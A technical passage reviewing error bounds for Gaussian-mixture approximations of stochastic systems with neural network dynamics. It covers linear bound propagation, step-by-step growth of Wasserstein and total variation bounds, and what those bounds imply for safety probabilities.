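| | 20 scenarios | 42.6 | 0.17 | 136 |
| | Mixture | 44.9 | 0 | 249 |
| Robot, one hump | Single Gaussian | 79.9 | 0 | 15.1 |
| | 20 scenarios | 80.8 | 0.10 | 550 |
| | Mixture | 80.0 | 0 | 86.4 |
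| Robot, two humps | Single Gaussian | 92.0 | 0 | 27.1 |
| | 20 scenarios | no valid run | 0.16 | 665 |
| | Mixture | 86.8 | 0.07 | 483 |

The first vortex result is the best evidence for the mixture. Although the noise has only one peak, the single-Gaussian controller was so conservative that it steered into the left half of the plane, and its cost was over 50% higher. The mixture controller stayed in the right half and avoided the obstacles. On the robot task with the same kind of noise, the two controllers performed equally well, and the single Gaussian was almost six times faster.

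The mixture controller is slower than one might expect. On the vortex task, it barely finishes within the 100-millisecond time step when the noise has one peak, and takes far longer than that when the noise has two. It also exceeds the robot task's 300-millisecond time step when the noise has two peaks. Prattis and colleagues used a laptop processor, and expect that running the components in parallel would speed up the controller considerably.

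The formal guarantee contributes almost nothing to these results. It assumes linear constraints and enough components, but the obstacles are elliptical and the experiments use three locations with fixed weights. For the robot, the controller's inequality for linear constraints can certify the required 99% only if the Wasserstein radius is below about 0.000004, and three locations leave a quantisation error of roughly 0.05. The guarantee is also open-loop: it covers a plan carried out unchanged to the end, whereas the controller replans after every action. Prattis and colleagues give both the open-loop guarantee and the small number of locations as reasons for the robot's violations.

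The simulations can't certify 99% either. After 20 runs without a violation, the chance of a violation in the next run could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Tested and untested cases

The main objection to this argument is that accuracy on the tested cases doesn't guarantee accuracy on others. The stretching rule had an error of only 0.14 standard deviations on the geostationary orbit, but 7.76 on the Earth–Moon orbit with the same number of components. An engineer couldn't detect the larger error from the predicted mixture alone and would have to run the simulations to find it.

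Practitioners reply that a loose bound may add little information. For instance, the bound that Figueiredo and colleagues compute for Mountain Car is too loose to show whether an approximation is good or bad. Simulations could show this, and an engineer who knows the range of starting states and disturbances can run thousands of them before switching the machine on. For a filter that gets a new measurement every second, running simulations beforehand is probably a better use of the computer than calculating a bound.

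The reply is weaker for rare events and for machines that will meet conditions nobody simulated. With a loose bound, users can at least see that they lack a guarantee, and adding components can tighten the bound. The output of an untested heuristic can look normal even when it is off by eight standard deviations.

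## How tightly linear bounds capture the network

A proved bound can be loose because the cells are too coarse or because the program overestimates how much the network varies. Adding components fixes the coarse cells. From the second step on, it does much less to reduce the overestimate, because the slope coefficients then have to hold over the whole state space.

Both the total variation theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues and the Wasserstein theorems need a guaranteed limit on how far f(x) can be from f(cᵢ). *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) reports that exact methods for finding such limits work only for networks with 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers. Methods based on Lipschitz constants scale to large networks but are generally very conservative. Linear bound propagation, a compromise between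 the two, computes one linear function below the network's output and another above it for a given region of inputs.

### From a region to two lines

The two-neuron network is f(x) = 0.8 relu(x) − 0.4 relu(−x). Suppose we want to bound it for x between −1 and 2.

The first neuron's input is x, which lies between −1 and 2, and the second neuron's input is −x, which lies between −2 and 1.

Next, we enclose each activation between two lines. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is already a straight line on the region and needs no enclosure. If the input z can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

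relu(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l).

For the lower line, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. A common rule is to use slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small. For the two neurons this gives

- x ≤ relu(x) ≤ 0.667x + 0.667,
- 0 ≤ relu(−x) ≤ 0.667 − 0.333x.

Finally, we substitute these lines into the formula for f. The upper bound on f uses the upper line of the first neuron, whose weight is positive, and the lower line of the second, whose weight is negative. The lower bound does the opposite. The result is

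0.933x − 0.267 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.533x + 0.533.

A line is largest and smallest at the ends of the region, so the output must be between −1.2 and 1.6. The true range is −0.4 to 1.6, so the upper limit is exact but the lower limit is 0.8 too low.

With several inputs, the region is a box. Mathiesen and colleagues find the maximum of a linear function on the box by taking the function's value at the centre and adding, for each input, the absolute value of its coefficient times half the box's width along that input. Subtracting these terms instead gives the minimum.

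Bounding a deeper network requires the range of every neuron's input in every layer. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) explain in *BaB-prob* that these ranges can come from applying the same procedure to the earlier layers, or from interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each neuron. The program then substitutes lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Mathiesen and colleagues use a version called CROWN and note that it also works when the network is combined with another continuous function, as it is when the network is a controller and f includes the plant.

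Substituting back to the input accounts for the fact that every neuron receives the same x, which interval arithmetic ignores. If the second neuron's weight were +0.4 instead of −0.4, interval arithmetic would give a maximum of 2.0, because it would let x be 2 for one neuron and −1 for the other. The linear bounds would give the correct maximum of 1.6. However, linear bounds are not always tighter. For the original network, interval arithmetic gives the exact range, −0.4 to 1.6, because both terms are smallest at x = −1 and largest at x = 2. Both methods are valid, so a program can run both and keep the tighter limit on each side.

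The errors can build up from layer to layer. Stacking two copies of the example network gives f(f(x)), which has two hidden layers and a true range of −0.16 to 1.28 on the same region. Linear bound propagation gives −1.44 to 1.28. The extra layer moves the true minimum closer to zero but moves the lower bound further from it.

### Cutting the region

Splitting the region at zero removes the whole gap. Between −1 and 0, neither neuron's input changes sign, and both bounds equal 0.4x, which is f itself. Between 0 and 2, both equal 0.8x.

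Changing the lower line also helps, but only for some values of x. With slope 0 for the first neuron, the lower bound on f becomes 0.133x − 0.267. Its minimum of −0.4 is correct, but at x = 2, where the earlier line was exact, it is 1.6 too low.

The choice of lower slope can affect the total variation bound. Suppose the cell runs from −0.1 to 0.1, its location is 0 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. f(x) is at most 0.8 standard deviations from f(0), so the largest s in the cell is 0.31. If both neurons have lower lines of slope 1, the propagated range is −0.12 to 0.12 and the upper bound on s rises to 0.45. With slope 0 for both, the range is exact. In several dimensions, it also helps to add the rescaling by the noise covariance to the network as a final linear layer, so that the program bounds the quantity used in the theorem directly instead of bounding f and rescaling afterwards.

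Both neurons in the example switch at x = 0, so a single cut is enough. In two dimensions, a neuron might switch along a diagonal such as x₁ = x₂, which no box edge can follow. Wang and Tsiotras instead split on the sign of the neuron's input. One subproblem assumes that the input is negative and the other that it is not, so the neuron's ReLU is linear in both. They prove that, for any ReLU network and any required probability, enough of these splits will determine whether the network's output is positive with at least that probability. The number of subproblems can double with each split, but they cite earlier work that found splitting on neurons considerably more efficient than cutting the input region for large networks, especially those with many inputs.

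Gaussian mixture methods use boxes as cells because their probabilities are easy to compute. The pieces used to bound f need not match the cells, so a program could keep a box as its cell and split neurons inside it. Wang and Tsiotras choose which neuron to split by the probability that its lower line is negative while its upper line is not. This rule would suit the total variation bound, which weights each cell by its probability. It suits the largest slope coefficient less well, since one steep and very unlikely region can determine that coefficient.

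Mathiesen and colleagues split the input region instead, guided by the gap between the upper and lower bounds. For one two-dimensional system, they show bounds on a 320 by 320 grid, which has over 100,000 boxes. Their method also handled a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, so it can handle networks as large as the pendulum model, but getting tight bounds is difficult.

Linear bounds on a sigmoid network are never exact, because the network has no kinks at which to split it into linear pieces. But for a single sigmoid neuron, halving the width of a small region reduces the gap between the best pair of parallel bounding lines to about a quarter of its previous size.

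### Lines that pass through the location

A slope coefficient without an offset requires more than a valid pair of lines. At x = cᵢ the right-hand side of ‖f(x) − f(cᵢ)‖^ρ ≤ αᵢ ‖x − cᵢ‖^ρ is zero, so lines that miss f(cᵢ) cannot prove it directly. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore use bounds of the form

A_low (x − c) ≤ f(x) − f(c) ≤ A_up (x − c),

where A_low and A_up are matrices and the inequalities hold for each coordinate.

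Ordinary bound propagation does not produce such lines. On the region from −1 to 2 with location 0, f is 0 at the location, but the two lines found above have the values −0.267 and 0.533 there. No suitable upper line exists, because a line through the origin must have a slope of at least 0.8 to stay above f on the right of zero and at most 0.4 to stay above it on the left. The same conflict arises for any location inside a region unless f is linear on the region.

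Cutting the region at the location fixes this. The slope can then be 0.4 to the left of zero and 0.8 to the right. In several dimensions, the location must be a corner of every box that touches it, so four boxes meet there in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Figueiredo and colleagues bound f on a separate partition of the state space, which allows such cuts, but they do not specify how to make them.

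Two other approaches avoid cutting at the location. One bounds slopes instead of values. Between any two inputs, a ReLU's output changes by 0 to 1 times as much as its input. In the example, this limits the slope of f to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The tightest limit is 0.8, because the two neurons are never active together, but 1.2 is slightly better than the 1.26 from multiplying the norms of the two layers.

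The other approach keeps the ordinary lines and treats their error at the location as an offset. In one dimension, suppose neither line is steeper than a, and neither misses f(c) by more than e. Then |f(x) − f(c)| ≤ a|x − c| + e, and for ρ = 2 one can use

α = (1 + t) a² and β = (1 + 1/t) e²

for any positive t. A small t keeps the slope coefficient low at the price of a large offset.

Regions far from the location are easier to handle because ordinary bounds on the output are enough. One can divide the largest change in f that these bounds allow by the smallest distance from the region to the location.

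### The sigmoid at 5

In the sigmoid example from the Wasserstein case, measuring slopes from the location at 5 reduces α from 0.25² = 0.0625 to 0.13² = 0.0169. The steepest chord from 5 ends near x = −1.7 and has a slope of 0.125, so the slope bound of 0.13 is nearly as tight as possible.

The method for distant regions can prove a limit on the slope of the line joining the sigmoid's point at 5 to its point at x. Below x = −3, the sigmoid differs from its value at 5 by less than 1 and x is at least 8 away from 5, so a single division shows that the slope is at most 0.125. Between −3 and 4, pieces one unit wide give a limit of 0.146, and pieces a quarter of a unit wide give 0.130. From 4 onwards, the slope of the curve itself is below 0.02, so the slope of the line is too.

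The alternative pair, α = 0.09² = 0.0081 with β = 0.4, tightens the ball bound only if the probability π of the location's cell is small enough. If every other location has a slope coefficient of at most 0.0081, switching to this pair reduces the square of the bound by 0.0088(θ + q)² and increases it by 0.4π. When θ + q is 1, the bound is therefore tighter if the cell holds less than 2.2% of the probability.

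The published algorithm never uses this pair. It considers only pure slopes and pure offsets, because mixed pairs are harder to optimise.

The algorithm stops at the first replacement that fails to lower the bound, which can end the search too early when two locations are equally steep. For example, suppose a mixture lies mostly around −5 and 5, with a location at each, and two more locations at −1 and 1 have a probability of 0.001 each. The steepest chord from either of these two has a slope of 0.236. If θ + q is 1, slopes alone give a bound of 0.236. Replacing the slope at −1 leaves the equal slope at 1 in place and adds an offset, so the bound rises slightly and the algorithm stops, even though replacing both would lower the bound to 0.129. Going through the whole list and keeping the smallest result would fix this with almost no extra computation.

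### The norm of a box

To compute an offset, the program finds lower and upper limits for each coordinate of f(x) − f(c). These limits define a box, and β should be the ρ-th power of the largest norm of any point in the box. Figueiredo and colleagues instead use the larger of the norms of two vectors, the vector of lower limits and the vector of upper limits.

That formula is wrong for vectors with more than one coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate can change by between −1 and 0, and the second by between 0 and 1. The vectors of lower and upper limits, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), both have norm 1, but the box of possible changes also contains the corner (−1, 1), whose norm is 1.41. With ρ = 2, the printed formula gives β = 1 when the correct value is 2. The correct rule takes the larger absolute value of the two limits in each coordinate and then computes the norm.

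The formula for the slope coefficient has the same flaw, since it uses the larger of the norms of A_low and A_up. If one coordinate of f can fall by as much as x moves while another rises by the same amount, the total change can be 1.41 times the movement of x.

The error is limited in any dimension because the ρ-th power of the largest norm in the box is at most the sum of the ρ-th powers of the two norms, and so at most twice the larger power. The same holds for slopes. Replacing "the larger of the two" with "the sum of the two" therefore makes both formulas valid. For ρ = 2, multiplying a single-step bound by √2 (about 1.41) also makes it valid.

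The printed formulas do not show that any reported result is wrong, because the code may compute the corner correctly. Some results would hold even if it did not. The sigmoid example has only one dimension, and in the linear benchmark, a model of four connected water tanks, the lower and upper matrices are equal. The Mountain Car bound of 3.0 at the tenth step is valid because it exceeds the largest distance that the range of the map allows. None of these reasons applies to the small three-dimensional network or to the pendulum network of Adams and colleagues, who compute their coefficients by the same method.

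The printed algorithm also omits a root. It starts from α_max(θ + q), but the theorem requires the ρ-th root of α_max. For the ReLU network, the printed version would multiply θ + q by 0.64 instead of 0.8, making the starting value too small. The code does seem to take the root, because the algorithm's bounds for the water tanks agree with the Lipschitz bounds to four decimal places, as they should for a linear system.

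### The gain in a single step

Figueiredo and colleagues compare their coefficients with the global Lipschitz constant on three systems. These results are for the first step, where the starting distribution is known and each coefficient has to hold only within its own cell.

| System | Lipschitz bound | Bound with computed coefficients | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional network | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.012 |
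| Mountain Car | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Water tanks (linear) | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.082 |

The computed coefficients reduce the bound by 40% for the network and by 13% for Mountain Car. They don't reduce it for the linear system, because its Lipschitz constant already describes the system as well as any pair of coefficients can.

The network's gain comes from where its states start. The network is a single sigmoid layer whose largest weight, 3, multiplies the first coordinate. At the sigmoid's steepest point, the layer scales this coordinate by 0.75, which largely determines the Lipschitz constant. But the coordinate's starting mean is 1.5, so a typical input to the neuron is 4.5, where the sigmoid's slope is only 0.011.

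A distribution near the sigmoid's steepest point gains much less. Figueiredo and colleagues also quantise a Gaussian with mean 0.2 and variance 0.5 and pass it through one sigmoid. Their bound with five locations is 0.05. The Lipschitz constant of 0.25 alone gives the same bound, since the best five locations leave a quantisation error of 0.20 and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

If the code uses the printed norm formulas, a valid bound for the three-dimensional network could be as high as 0.172, which would still be 15% below the Lipschitz bound. For Mountain Car, the same correction could cancel the gain over the Lipschitz bound.

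The gains can be larger when the starting distribution is itself uncertain, because offsets cap the bound when f is bounded. For a single sigmoid, a pure offset gives a smaller bound than the Lipschitz constant once θ + q exceeds 4. Figueiredo and colleagues say that their bounds can be smaller by orders of magnitude, but the single-step results from a known distribution show much smaller gains.

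None of these comparisons involves a network with more than one layer. Adams and colleagues report radii for the two-layer pendulum network but no Lipschitz bound for comparison. They list less conservative coefficients as one of two directions for future work.

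## How the error bound changes from step to step

Over a long horizon, the error made in any one step matters less than what later steps do to it. The total variation and Wasserstein methods treat old errors differently. For total variation, let e(k) be the bound at step k and d(k) the new error from that step's cells. The 2024 theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues only adds:

e(k+1) = e(k) + d(k).

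For the Wasserstein distance, θ(k) is the radius, q the quantisation error and θ_w the uncertainty about the noise distribution. If every slope coefficient comes from the Lipschitz constant L and there are no offsets, the rule is

θ(k+1) = θ_w + L (θ(k) + q).

The bound therefore carries a total variation error forward unchanged, but it multiplies a Wasserstein error by L at every step, so that error grows if L > 1 and shrinks if L < 1.

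### Where the radius settles

When L is below one, the shrinking of old errors eventually balances the new ones. Setting θ(k+1) equal to θ(k) gives the balance point:

(θ_w + L q) / (1 − L).

Adams and colleagues prove that the radius ends up no higher than this limit, however uncertain the starting distribution, as long as the quantisation error never exceeds q. With L = 0.8, a quantisation error of 0.02 and known noise, the limit is 0.016 / 0.2 = 0.08. With L = 1.2 there is no limit, and the radius reaches about 4.5 after 20 steps. The table compares these two cases with a total variation bound that grows by 0.02 per step. The two distances have different units, so only their patterns of growth are comparable.

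| Steps | Total variation | Wasserstein, L = 0.8 | Wasserstein, L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.079 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.080 | 1,092 |

L also determines which steps need the finest cells. With L = 1.2, the first step contributes an error of 0.024, which grows to 0.77 by step 20, so accuracy at the start matters most. With L = 0.8, the first step's error is negligible by step 20, and most of the radius comes from the last few steps.

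Predictive controllers avoid the worst of this growth because they predict only a short way ahead. The controller of Prattis and colleagues replans from a fresh measurement at every step, so its first predicted distribution is exact and errors build up only from the second. With L = 1.2 and q = 0.02, the radius would be 0.50 at the end of a ten-step plan and 1.4 at the end of a fifteen-step one.

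### Does a total variation bound have to grow?

Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier total variation bounds as growing linearly with time for any f. The 2024 experiments fit this description. One of the linear systems tested shrinks every distance by at least 12% per step, yet its total variation bound rises from 0.004 to 0.061 over ten steps. At that pace, the bound would reach 1 at around step 160.

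However, the theorem doesn't account for how noise can reduce old errors. One can derive the theorem by pairing states from the true distribution with states from the mixture, so that they differ with probability at most e(k), and then counting every unequal pair as still unequal after the step. But the noise can make some of these pairs equal. Suppose f sends two different states to points one noise standard deviation apart. The bell curves around those points share 62% of their area, so one can pair the noise so that the two states coincide after the step with probability 0.62.

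Let λ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two starting states. This number is called Dobrushin's contraction coefficient. Unequal pairs stay unequal with probability at most λ, so the rule improves to

e(k+1) = λ e(k) + d(k).

If λ is below one and the new error never exceeds d, the bound settles at d / (1 − λ) or lower.

This rule has the same form as the Wasserstein rule, and *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz, 2024) covers both with one theorem. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance of order 1 when any two different points count as a distance of 1 apart. If the dynamics multiply distances by at most 1 − α and each step adds an error of at most ε, the error after n steps from a known start is at most ε times the smaller of n and 1/α. In either distance, this bound grows linearly with n unless the dynamics are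 contracting (α > 0), in which case it stops growing at ε/α.

What remains is to find λ. If the outputs of f are never more than D apart, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, then

λ = 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, give this formula for a message that passes along a chain of relays. Each relay computes a signal of limited size from what it received, and the next relay receives that signal plus Gaussian noise. This is the system x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k), where f is the relay's computation and w(k) is the noise. The message's influence decays exponentially along the chain, and an approximation error from an earlier step decays in the same way. *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels* (2015) covers other kinds of additive noise, for which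 λ is the largest total variation distance between the noise distribution and a copy shifted by up to D.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies the coefficient to a bounded function with Gaussian noise. Its formula uses the largest output instead of D, the largest distance between outputs. The result is valid if outputs cannot be negative, as with a sigmoid. For outputs between −1 and 1, the formula can understate D by a factor of up to 1.41, so using D directly is safer.

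The benefit depends heavily on the ratio of D to σ. At D = 2σ, λ is 0.68, and a new error of 0.02 per step leads to a limit of 0.063. At D = 4σ, λ is 0.954 and the limit is 0.44. At D = 10σ, λ is 0.9999994, which is too close to one to give a useful limit. Accurate learned models have small noise terms, so their λ is usually close to one.

In some systems, error from earlier steps persists. The steep neuron f(x) = tanh(5x), with noise of standard deviation 0.1, sends most states close to −1 or +1, which are 20 standard deviations apart. If the mixture puts 55% of the probability near +1 and the correct figure is 50%, the error of 0.05 will remain after thousands of steps because states almost never cross between the two sides.

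None of the four systems in the 2024 paper has a bounded f, so λ is one for all of them. Polyanskiy and Wu show that total variation still shrinks if the signal is limited only on average, but much more slowly. The influence of the original message after n relays can fall as slowly as 1/log n. For an approximation error, the reduction is too small to matter. If the average size of f(x) is one noise standard deviation under both the true distribution and the mixture, an error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.48 or less in one step, but an error of 0.2 may shrink by less than a millionth of its size. In the worst case, the two distributions agree except for a small amount of probability, which they place so far apart that it barely overlaps even after the noise is added.

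For a contracting system, the Wasserstein radius avoids this problem. If f(x) and f(c) are on average a distance r apart before the noise is added, the total variation distance afterwards is at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. In the example with L = 0.8, r never exceeds 0.08, so with noise of standard deviation 0.1 the total variation distance is at most 0.31 at every future step, even if f is unbounded. This bound is loose, but reducing the quantisation error to 0.002 lowers it to 0.03. With the original cells and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the bound would be almost 1.

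### Fifty steps

In the 2025 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues ran three systems for 50 steps. The table shows their Monte Carlo estimate of the Wasserstein distance, the bound with computed slope and offset coefficients, and the bound from the Lipschitz constant alone.

| System | Monte Carlo estimate | Computed coefficients | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional network | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.356 |
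| Mountain Car | 0.068 | 3.18 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Water tanks (linear) | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

The network's error bound has settled by step 50 at 0.160, the same value as at step 10. The network's outputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, so a distance of 0.160 is small enough to be informative. The computed coefficients put the bound 40% below the Lipschitz bound after the first step and 55% below it after 50 steps. The gap grows because a smaller slope reduces both the new error and the share of the old error that carries over.

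The bound for the water tanks rises to 0.526 at step 8 and then falls to 0.479, probably because the wide spread of the starting distribution shrinks, leaving less to quantise. This system is a useful test because it is linear, so any looseness in the bound does not come from the slopes. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.747, so the final bound corresponds to a new error of 0.121 per step multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.747) = 3.95. The bound is six times the estimated distance. Part of the gap probably comes from the triangle inequality, which adds the errors from different steps as though they all pushed the state in the same direction, but they partly cancel. If they were uncorrelated, their squares would add instead, and the total would be about 0.18.

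Like the bound of 3.0 at step 10, the bound of 3.18 for Mountain Car is uninformative because the map's limited range already guarantees a smaller error. Even with the noise included, any single point in that range is within 2.55 of the true distribution, and showing this requires no cells or computation. The computed bound exceeds 2.55 at step 7 and then levels off above it.

### One step and many steps

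The Lipschitz bound for Mountain Car is more than ten trillion times the size of the state space. The published values fit a rule that doubles the previous error at each step and adds about 0.155. The Monte Carlo estimate, however, rises only from 0.026 at the first step to 0.068 at the fiftieth.

The bound grows too fast partly because its factor of 2 is too high. One step of the car's map stretches a distance by at most about 1.62, but using 1.62 would still give a bound in the billions at step 50. A much bigger reason is that the rule applies the worst possible stretch at every step, which the car cannot undergo. In this model one coordinate is the car's speed and the other its position, and each step adds the speed to the position. Two cars whose speeds differ by 0.1 drift apart by about 0.1 per step, so the distance between them grows steadily instead of doubling. Over ten steps, even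 with the hill's effect, the map stretches distances by a factor of at most about 11, whereas multiplying the one-step factors gives about 125 using 1.62 and 1,024 using 2.

This is even clearer for the Dubins car. Its one-step Lipschitz constant is exactly 2 in the 2025 experiments, because an error in heading becomes an error in position. But the car turns by 0.6 radians per step, so after ten steps it has driven almost a full circle and most of the position error has cancelled. Without noise, the ten steps together increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most 1.42, while multiplying the one-step constants again gives 2^10 = 1,024.

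*Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) gives an error bound for learned models of chaotic systems, with a constant L above one. It describes L as a worst case over all states and distinguishes it from the Lyapunov exponent, the average long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Nearby trajectories in a chaotic system do separate exponentially, so some of the exponential growth in this bound is real, whereas for the two cars the exponential growth comes from the method.

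One remedy is to bound several steps at once. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (2015) requires only that n steps together multiply distances by at most Cρⁿ, with ρ below one. C can be large, so the system may stretch distances at first as long as it shrinks them eventually. An error of ε per step then adds up to at most Cε/(1 − ρ). Figueiredo and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, which would use the properties of repeated applications of f instead of bounding each step separately. However, ten steps of a two-layer neural network amount to a network with twenty layers, and linear bounds usually get looser with depth.

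Another remedy is to measure distance differently, which the theorem of Rudolf and colleagues permits. Take a stable linear system with

x₁(k+1) = 0.8 x₁(k) + x₂(k) and x₂(k+1) = 0.8 x₂(k).

The system's one-step Lipschitz constant is 1.44, so the usual rule gives a bound that grows without limit. Recording x₂ in units ten times smaller lowers the constant to 0.85, and the bound levels off. This change also makes an error in x₂ count ten times as much when it first enters the bound, but that factor does not compound over time.

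### The neural pendulum

The pendulum model of Adams and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, is the hardest test of a neural network in these papers. They computed the radius after 20 steps for this model and two other systems, each at three levels of uncertainty about the noise distribution. The starting distribution is known to within 0.001 in each case.

| System | θ_w = 0.001 | θ_w = 0.01 | θ_w = 0.1 | Increase per unit of θ_w |
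|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 0.358 | 0.393 | 0.748 | 3.9 |
| Double Spiral | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.544 | 4.9 |
| Neural pendulum | 0.423 | 0.610 | 2.488 | 20.9 |

The last column shows how strongly each system accumulates uncertainty about the noise. For the water tanks, the rule predicts 1/(1 − 0.747) = 3.95, which agrees well with the value in that column. In a contracting system, each step's contribution shrinks quickly, so the multiplier stays small however long the system runs.

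The Double Spiral also behaves as the rule predicts for L = 0.8, and Adams and colleagues use it to illustrate a radius that settles. But its map rotates the two halves of the plane in opposite directions, so it jumps at the line between them. Two states just either side of the line, 0.5 from the origin, land about 0.31 apart however close together they were. The map therefore has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem about the limit does not apply. The reported radii seem to leave out the jump. A valid rule would add as much as 0.61 times the locations' root mean square distance from the origin at every step. The radius would still settle, since the states approach the origin, but at a higher value. The double vortex task of Prattis and colleagues also switches between two rules that give different results along a line, so any radius for that system would need a similar correction.

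For the pendulum, the multiplier of 20.9 is very close to the number of steps, 20. In Adams and colleagues' results, the radius grows almost entirely by addition, though they attribute its sharp rise to exponential accumulation. Adding a noise radius of 0.1 at each of 20 steps would contribute 2.0, and the actual contribution is 2.09. Raising the starting uncertainty from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the final radius by 0.108, so an initial error grows by only 9% over the 20 steps. Both results fit an effective slope of about 1.004 per step.

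This makes it possible to divide the radius of 0.423 among its causes. Uncertainty about the noise contributes about 0.02, and uncertainty about the start about 0.001. The remaining 0.40 comes from quantising the mixture and merging its components, at a rate of about 0.02 per step. When the noise radius is 0.1, the same 0.40 is a small part of the total of 2.488, so adding components would hardly reduce the total. Reducing it substantially would require more data about the noise or a smaller slope.

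It is unclear how much smaller the slope could be. If it is this large because the network bounds are loose, as Adams and colleagues believe, a better method might prove a slope of 0.9, which would reduce the noise contribution from 2.09 to 0.88. However, the distance between some states of a real pendulum can grow slightly in one step, because the pendulum's speed changes its angle, even when friction eventually brings it to rest. The slope of 1.004 could therefore be nearly correct for a single step, and proving contraction would then require a bound over several steps or a different measure of distance.

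Computing the trained network's slopes at many sampled states and taking the largest could help tell these explanations apart. The largest slope is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, and computing it does not require linear bounds. If it were 1.004, tighter bound propagation could not bring the Lipschitz constant below one. If it were 0.9 even after a thorough search, the looseness would most likely lie in the network bounds, although sampling alone could not prove it.

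## What a distance bound says about safety

Adding a total variation bound to the mixture's probability of an unsafe set gives an upper limit on the true probability, and subtracting it gives a lower limit.

### The obstacle experiment

Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) placed an unsafe region in the path of the linear system that starts in two clusters. They computed the upper limit at each of ten steps and compared it with the share of 10,000 simulated runs in the region at that step.

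| Step | Proved upper limit | Simulated probability | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 21.5% | 18.4% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 42.1% | 38.0% | 4.1 |
| 7 | 25.6% | 20.9% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 5.8% | 0% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 6.2% | 0% | 6.2 |

The limits are informative while the system crosses the region. At step 6, the proved upper limit of 42.1% is only four percentage points above the simulated figure. The distance bound also gives a lower limit. The bound never shrinks over time and is at most 5.8 points at step 9, so it is at most 5.8 points at step 6. The mixture's probability at step 6 is therefore at least 36.3%, and the true probability is at least 30.5%. This proves that the system violates any requirement to keep the probability below 30.5%.

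At step 10, none of the 10,000 simulated runs is in the region, which puts the probability of being there below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The limit from the distance bound is 6.2%, nearly all of which comes from the total variation bound of 0.061. This limit is calculated by adding the bound to the probability under the approximation, so it can never be smaller than the bound. The approximation therefore could not certify a 5% requirement at step 10 for any obstacle, however far away.

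### One step and the whole run

Each row of the table covers a single step, but an engineer usually wants to know the chance of hitting the obstacle at least once over all the steps. The simplest upper bound on that chance is the union bound, which adds up the bounds for the separate steps. Here the sum is 115%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

Better approximations would not help much. The simulated probabilities alone add up to 81%, because a run that spends three steps in the region counts three times. Knowing the exact distribution at every step would only place the chance of a hit between 38% and 81%.

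Adding a "crashed" state to the system extends the total variation theorem to the whole run. The system enters this state one step after reaching the unsafe region and never leaves it. The probability of being in the region or crashed at step 10 is then the probability of reaching the region at any of the ten steps. If no cell straddles the region's edge, all the states in an unsafe cell move to the same place as the cell's location, so these cells add no error. The other cells contribute as before, and the proof still holds. The probability of reaching the region during the run is then at most the mixture's probability of doing so plus the final bound, which would be about six percentage points here. Tkachev and Abate's bounds on whole trajectories serve the same purpose.

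The Wasserstein theorems do not allow this change. Two arbitrarily close states on opposite sides of the region's edge would be mapped to points that are not close, so no finite slope coefficient could bound the distance between those points without an offset.

### Turning a Wasserstein bound into a probability

One reason Figueiredo and colleagues give for using the Wasserstein distance is that convergence in it guarantees weak convergence. The probability of an event therefore approaches the correct value as the radius shrinks to zero, provided that the true distribution puts no probability exactly on the event's boundary. But weak convergence doesn't bound the error at any particular radius, so we need an additional argument to get such a bound.

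Suppose the radius is 0.01 and the noise has variance 0.001 in every direction, as in the experiments of Prattis and colleagues. The standard deviation σ of the noise is then 0.032.

Prattis and colleagues treat unsafe sets with a flat boundary, such as everything beyond a wall. Measure the state's position along a line perpendicular to the wall, and plot the probability of lying to the left of each point, once for the true distribution and once for the mixture. The area between the two curves is the Wasserstein distance of order 1 along this line, so it is at most 0.01. Now suppose that the curves differ by δ at the wall. The mixture's curve cannot climb faster than the mixture's highest possible density, 1/(σ√(2π)) = 12.6, and the true curve never falls. On one side of the wall, the gap therefore needs a distance of at least δ/12.6 to close, and it encloses a triangle of area δ²/(2 × 12.6).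 Since this area is at most 0.01,

δ ≤ √(2 × 12.6 × 0.01) = 0.50.

So if the mixture puts 0.1% of its probability beyond the wall, the true figure could be 50%. Because the bound grows with the square root of the radius, even a small radius allows a large error in the probability. Certifying the controller's 99% requirement would take a radius below 0.000004, even if the mixture itself put no probability beyond the wall. If the controller uses a stricter threshold that limits violations under the mixture to 0.5%, the radius must be below 0.000001.

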